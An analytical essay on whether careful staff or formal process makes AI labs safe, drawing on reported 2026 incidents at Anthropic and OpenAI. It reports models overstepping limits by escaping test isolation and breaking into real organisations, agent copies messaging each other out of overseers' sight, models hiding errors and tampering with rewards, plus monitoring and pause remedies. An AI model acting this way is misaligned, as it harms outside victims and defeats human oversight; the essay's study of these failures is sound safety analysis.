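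*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The formulas were still more accurate when the judges were more experienced, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

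A formula treats the same facts the same way every time, whereas a tired or worried expert may not. Its designers can compare thousands of past cases with their outcomes to see which facts matter. AI labs cannot do this for catastrophes. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have ten outcomes for every factor in a formula, so a formula with five warning signs would need data on about 50 catastrophes.

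Robyn Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas giving every factor equal weight also tended to beat experts, so a designer may not need outcome data to set the weights. But the designer still has to know which facts are warning signs. A model that behaves perfectly throughout its safety tests may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested, so a rule that counted good behaviour as reassuring could make matters worse.

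Meehl and Grove's findings do apply to frequent, smaller judgments inside labs. For example, reviewers often decide whether a model cheated on a coding task, and someone can later check the code. With a few thousand checked cases, a lab could test whether a simple rule is more accurate than its reviewers, and use whichever does better.

### What insiders notice

Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a certain night, but an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

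In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to the model behind ChatGPT. Automatic tests and a trial with some users gave good results, but a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and found that it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that it had been wrong to overrule the testers and that it had no test for flattery at the time.

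Insiders also see models before the public does. Mowshowitz points out that the recent progress in Anthropic's released models could be explained as a single jump, but that the internal models make a lasting acceleration much more likely. Even an outsider with excellent judgment would have lacked those data. This access is the strongest reason to trust staff judgment, but careless employees have it too, so it is a better reason to listen to insiders than to hire careful ones.

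### Warnings that came true and warnings that did not

Insiders and former insiders have made many predictions about AI, with mixed results:

- Testers at OpenAI had doubts about the ChatGPT update in 2025, and they were right.
- Employees of several labs said before METR's study that AI was speeding up their research. METR largely confirmed it at Anthropic, though not the size of the speed-up that staff reported.
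- Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with colleagues in 2025, forecasting that AI would soon accelerate AI research. By Mowshowitz's reckoning, METR's estimate is several months ahead of that forecast.
- OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, such as fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.
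- Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Google rejected the claim, and few researchers accepted it.
- Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. Nobody has publicly linked such an attack to an AI model, but the warning was about what models would make possible, so it is hard to call it wrong.

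The share of listed warnings that came true is not a fair measure of staff accuracy. The list contains only warnings that became public, and people remember the ones that came true. OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged some former employees from speaking out. Many warnings also lack a date or measurable outcome. The fears that insiders described to Axios in November 2026 are too recent to assess.

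Suppose a lab makes 100 releases, of which 10 are dangerous. Staff object to 8 of the dangerous ones and 18 of the safe ones, so 8 of their 26 warnings (31 per cent) are correct. If newspapers report 6 of the correct warnings and only 2 of the false alarms, readers will think staff are correct 75 per cent of the time. Neither percentage includes the two dangerous releases that staff missed.

Successful warnings are hard to verify because they prevent the harm they predict. If a lab delays a model and repairs it because a tester objected, nothing bad happens, and the tester may look overly cautious. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 could have prevented some misuse, though other groups were soon building similar models.

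Labs could avoid some of these problems by keeping a private record of staff forecasts. Before each release, employees would write down the chance of particular events within a fixed period, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside system. An outside body would keep the answers and could later check whether events that staff gave a 10 per cent chance happened about one time in ten. It would take years to learn much about how well staff predict rare disasters, but a lab could find out fairly soon which employees judge everyday failures well.

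Even a low hit rate might be good enough. In the example above, acting on every warning would stop 8 dangerous releases and cause 18 needless delays. That would be worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than 2.25 times as much harm as a delay.

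## What the labs blamed for their accidents in 2026

In 2026, AI models from at least four companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic and OpenAI investigated their own cases and published long accounts of the causes. These accounts help test premise 4, that what an organisation does determines how safe its systems are. If the premise is right, the investigators should mostly have found things the company did or failed to do, such as leaving a test computer connected to the internet. But a lab could do everything well and still have an accident if the causes were mostly model behaviour that nobody yet knows how to train out.

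### Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Staff saw signs that models might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped the tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three break-ins.

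In each case, staff had given a Claude model an exercise in which it had to break into an invented company's computer and retrieve a piece of data. The instructions said that the model had no internet access. It did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. The models ended up attacking real organisations. One got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. Nobody noticed the earliest case, which dated from April, for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

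Anthropic's staff had been working hard on security. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. But the effort overlooked safety tests, especially those that outside partners ran. BP's managers at Texas City had likewise worked hard on one kind of danger and missed another.

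### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face also began in tests of hacking ability, and the main culprit was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. Copies of it were supposed to work separately and offline. They found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, where they looked for answers to their test questions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August make it possible to follow what staff knew:

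- In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the agents' messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not know about the messages or understand their importance.
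- On 8 July agents were online again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July another alert led to a fuller investigation, and the next day OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI. On 17 July OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

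OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The team that saw warning signs in late May did so about six weeks before the break-in, so people noticed the danger early, as the defenders of careful staff would expect. It is unclear whether that team told anyone in charge, but the leaders did not know about the danger in July, which looks like structural secrecy. The decision on 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the on-call staff had the main facts and misjudged them.

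OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders in June could not have shown this, because they had traced their alert to real activity by the agents. If the new rule had covered that alert, the same people would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. NASA's managers failed to put it on those who wanted to launch Challenger.

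The test itself encouraged the agents to look beyond the permitted methods. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have had no solution. They made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. A model that has learned to keep trying will look for other methods when the permitted ones fail.

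Several of these causes support premise 4. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, monitored the tests, or used the instructions and controls from the public version of ChatGPT. In a later experiment, those instructions and controls reduced the models' tendency to attack other systems by a factor of more than 100. The failed isolation of the test computers supports the premise less clearly, because OpenAI had checked the isolation in advance and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

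### Two pauses and a safety case

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, while it strengthened its defences. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI gave two reasons: the July attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitored, so a rival that skipped the monitoring could save a lot of money.

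The new defences failed to contain another model a month later. On 20 September a configuration error gave an internal research model limited internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. This time the monitoring system caught the model, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

After the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation in May, OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognise what its models were doing. In the September episode, it apparently took less than a day. Most of the staff were presumably the same, so the improvement probably came from the new monitoring and from staff being more alert after July. Two cases are very little evidence, though, and the September one may have been easier to spot.

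During the second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to document its safety arguments before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new model may behave in unexpected ways.

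OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, brings these changes together. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff and again before release. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if that system fails. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. OpenAI concedes that no amount of isolation is certain to contain a more capable model, so it keeps using its strongest models to attack its own barriers.

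### Counting the remedies

Several other cases came to light between July and October:

- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of an exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice then, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).
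- On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures in a model built for long tasks, which the company's tests had missed and which appeared only when staff began using it.
- Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported on 16 September that OpenAI was also starting a new process for reporting safety problems internally. The models had hidden errors, misused login details and moved files online, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.
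- On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that had worked around restrictions or submitted a form on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. In one case a model sent a false tip to a police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

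The October cases arose both in tests and in ordinary work, such as searching the web and filling in forms. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that Anthropic attributed most of them to persistence. When a model could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some failures, but pointed out that people give models vague tasks every day.

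The table sorts the remedies by what they changed:

- **People:** the organisation hired, dismissed, replaced or moved staff.
- **Process:** it changed its tests, monitoring, technical controls or written procedures.
- **Governance:** it changed who may approve or stop work.
- **Model training:** it changed how its models learn.

A remedy counts if the organisation reported making or starting the change because of the case. Cases that an organisation reported as a group share one entry, and an entry can count under several headings.

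| Case | What failed | Who or what noticed | How long it took | What the remedy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three break-ins | Isolation, monitoring, model behaviour | Staff searching old records | About three months for the earliest | Process, model training |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in, from January | Isolation, monitoring, model behaviour | Staff gathering records for METR | About seven months | Process, model training |
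| UK institute's test of Claude | Model behaviour, with internet access allowed | The institute | Unclear | Process |
| Anthropic: actions on real websites | Unclear instructions, model behaviour | Anthropic | Two months in one case | Process |
| OpenAI: model for long tasks | Earlier tests, model behaviour | OpenAI, once staff used the model | Unclear | Process, model training |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Isolation, monitoring, handling of warnings, model behaviour | A team in May, alerts in June and July | About eight weeks | People, process, governance, model training |
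| OpenAI: six further cases | Model behaviour | OpenAI | Unclear | Process |
| OpenAI: September internet access | Isolation, model behaviour | Monitoring system | Apparently the same day | Process |

The two labs changed their processes in all eight entries, model training in four, governance in one and staffing in one. The staffing change was OpenAI's transfer of existing staff to security, safety and alignment work. Neither lab reported dismissing or replacing anyone. Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers does not count because it came before the incidents were known.

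Some of the coding is debatable. For example, Anthropic now asks outside testers to isolate their exercises, check that each task is solvable, and monitor every run. These rules count as process because they concern how testers carry out tests, but someone who saw them as limits on who may test a model would count governance in three entries instead of one.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions Meta's, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports Google's. The table omits both because it relies on investigators' own accounts of causes and remedies.

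### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic called its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model that lets it act. On this view the models had behaved more or less reasonably, because staff had told them that everything they could reach was a simulation. Anthropic also compared its cases favourably with OpenAI's, and expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target.

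By 31 August the company was blaming the models as well as its own security. On 9 September Anthropic reported two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

The July diagnosis had relied heavily on what the models wrote while they worked. Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and investigators had largely taken this at face value. They later tested the claim by restarting the model partway through the recorded attack and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the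 history of the attack, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

These experiments also undermined the July report's optimism. The newest model had originally stopped its attack, but it continued in most of the reruns, so the first outcome may have been luck. In a simulation of Mythos 5's case, two later models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

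The new diagnosis makes premise 4 less secure, though the premise holds better for containing models than for making them trustworthy. Anthropic still believed that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, so its containment measures were decisive. But its checks before release had not revealed how badly the models might behave, and it could not find a single cause in their training for the biased reasoning.

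### Careful staff investigating their own work

Anthropic's first diagnosis was more comfortable for the company than its later one because it blamed a partner and a misunderstanding, but this does not mean anyone was dishonest. Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose the cases quickly, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It corrected itself publicly within six weeks, even though this did some damage to its reputation. The correction is good evidence that its staff were willing to find their own mistakes, but it does not show that they could avoid making them.

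The July review missed the fourth break-in. Staff found it only while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, before the investigators had started work.

The second search covered some 3,400 times as many records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of the search. A search that detected only half of all such cases would still have found all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). Claude may also have missed cases in its review, since Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's written reasoning led that monitor to treat the attack as a simulation.

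Reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed some correct warnings from software that flags training exercises in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. As a result, the flawed exercises stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was producing new exercises faster than it could check them, so even careful reviewers had little time for each one. Anthropic responded by tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

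Outsiders have so far examined only part of this record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This period includes the break-in but not the warning signs in late May or the decision on 27 June not to stop the test. Those earlier events are the most informative about staff judgment, and the public account of them comes from OpenAI itself. That account is fairly unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

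METR's investigation of Anthropic should be broader, because the agreement that Anthropic announced on 9 September lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees give it confidential information. The first phase was to last eight weeks and could be extended. METR had apparently published no findings by early December. Jurkovic and colleagues completed METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report separately, without this access.

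### Cautious labs and similar failures

Anthropic is the obvious test of the strong claim that careful staff are enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that Anthropic has usually been more openly cautious than OpenAI, and even Coxon, who resigned in protest, thought its staff understood the risks better. Yet both companies' models broke into real organisations within months of each other, during tests meant to make the models safer. Both companies had switched off their usual safeguards, had not monitored the tests properly, and had trained models that kept trying when they should have stopped.

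One careful lab with a serious failure is enough to refute the strong claim. If every accident, including Anthropic's, is taken as proof that the staff were not careful enough, the claim can never be proved wrong, and a lab can't use it to judge in advance whether its people are good enough.

Reputation was also a poor guide to what the labs did next. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its work, while Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused work, halting its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

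The evidence is better for the weak claim, that careful staff lower the risk. Anthropic's cases were less severe than OpenAI's. Each involved a single copy of a model, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other copies or hide what had happened. The company suspects that its earlier work on training helped. In February staff noticed signs that a model was learning to please its graders, and discarded three days of training. In April they stopped changing their training exercises for about a month and withdrew more than a tenth of the exercises for repairs.

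Anthropic tested whether this work mattered by deliberately training a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is fairly good evidence that checking the exercises makes models safer. It is weaker evidence about staff, because a less concerned company might do the same work to stop its products from cheating customers.

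### Who searched, and who disclosed

A better argument for careful staff is that the public record depends on them. The victims in Anthropic's case had not detected the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept quiet. Instead, its staff investigated, told the victims, and published the results.

This is a plausible reason to value careful staff, but it has limits. The January break-in went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic began its large search only when OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it, although the staff then acted fast. OpenAI also disclosed a great deal, including its own responders' mistakes, so openness does not clearly separate the two labs. Both companies had other reasons to publish as well. Victims might have found out anyway, and each company was heading for a stock market listing, where hiding a serious incident could have led to lawsuits.

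The count of remedies may also understate the role of individuals, because companies find changes to process the easiest to announce. A new monitoring system sounds reassuring and embarrasses nobody, whereas dismissing an employee is usually private and may end in court. Anthropic said that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for faults in the system instead of culprits, partly so that people will report mistakes honestly. Such an investigation would produce a list of process remedies even if one person's bad decision had been the main cause. The table is therefore good evidence of what the labs chose to change and say publicly, but weak evidence that people mattered less than process. The on-call decision in June and the dismissed warnings at Anthropic show that individual judgments played a part.

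The most serious limit is that there is no lab with careless staff to compare with. If there were one and it had suffered ten times as many break-ins, the evidence for the weak claim would look very strong. The strong claim can be tested without this comparison, because a single serious accident at a careful lab would disprove it.

The UK institute has no product to sell and exists to make AI safer, but it still ran tests in which a model harmed outsiders, so commercial pressure is not the only explanation for such failures. METR, which also tests models and is outside the industry, said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR 2026).

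Neither record measures the staff's judgment. The institute saw the problem in 21 per cent of its 43 runs, while Anthropic's July review found it in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The institute had deliberately connected its exercise to the internet, and Anthropic's runs covered many models and tasks. At Anthropic's rate, an evaluator that ran 1,000 tests would find no cases about 96 per cent of the time, however careful its staff were.
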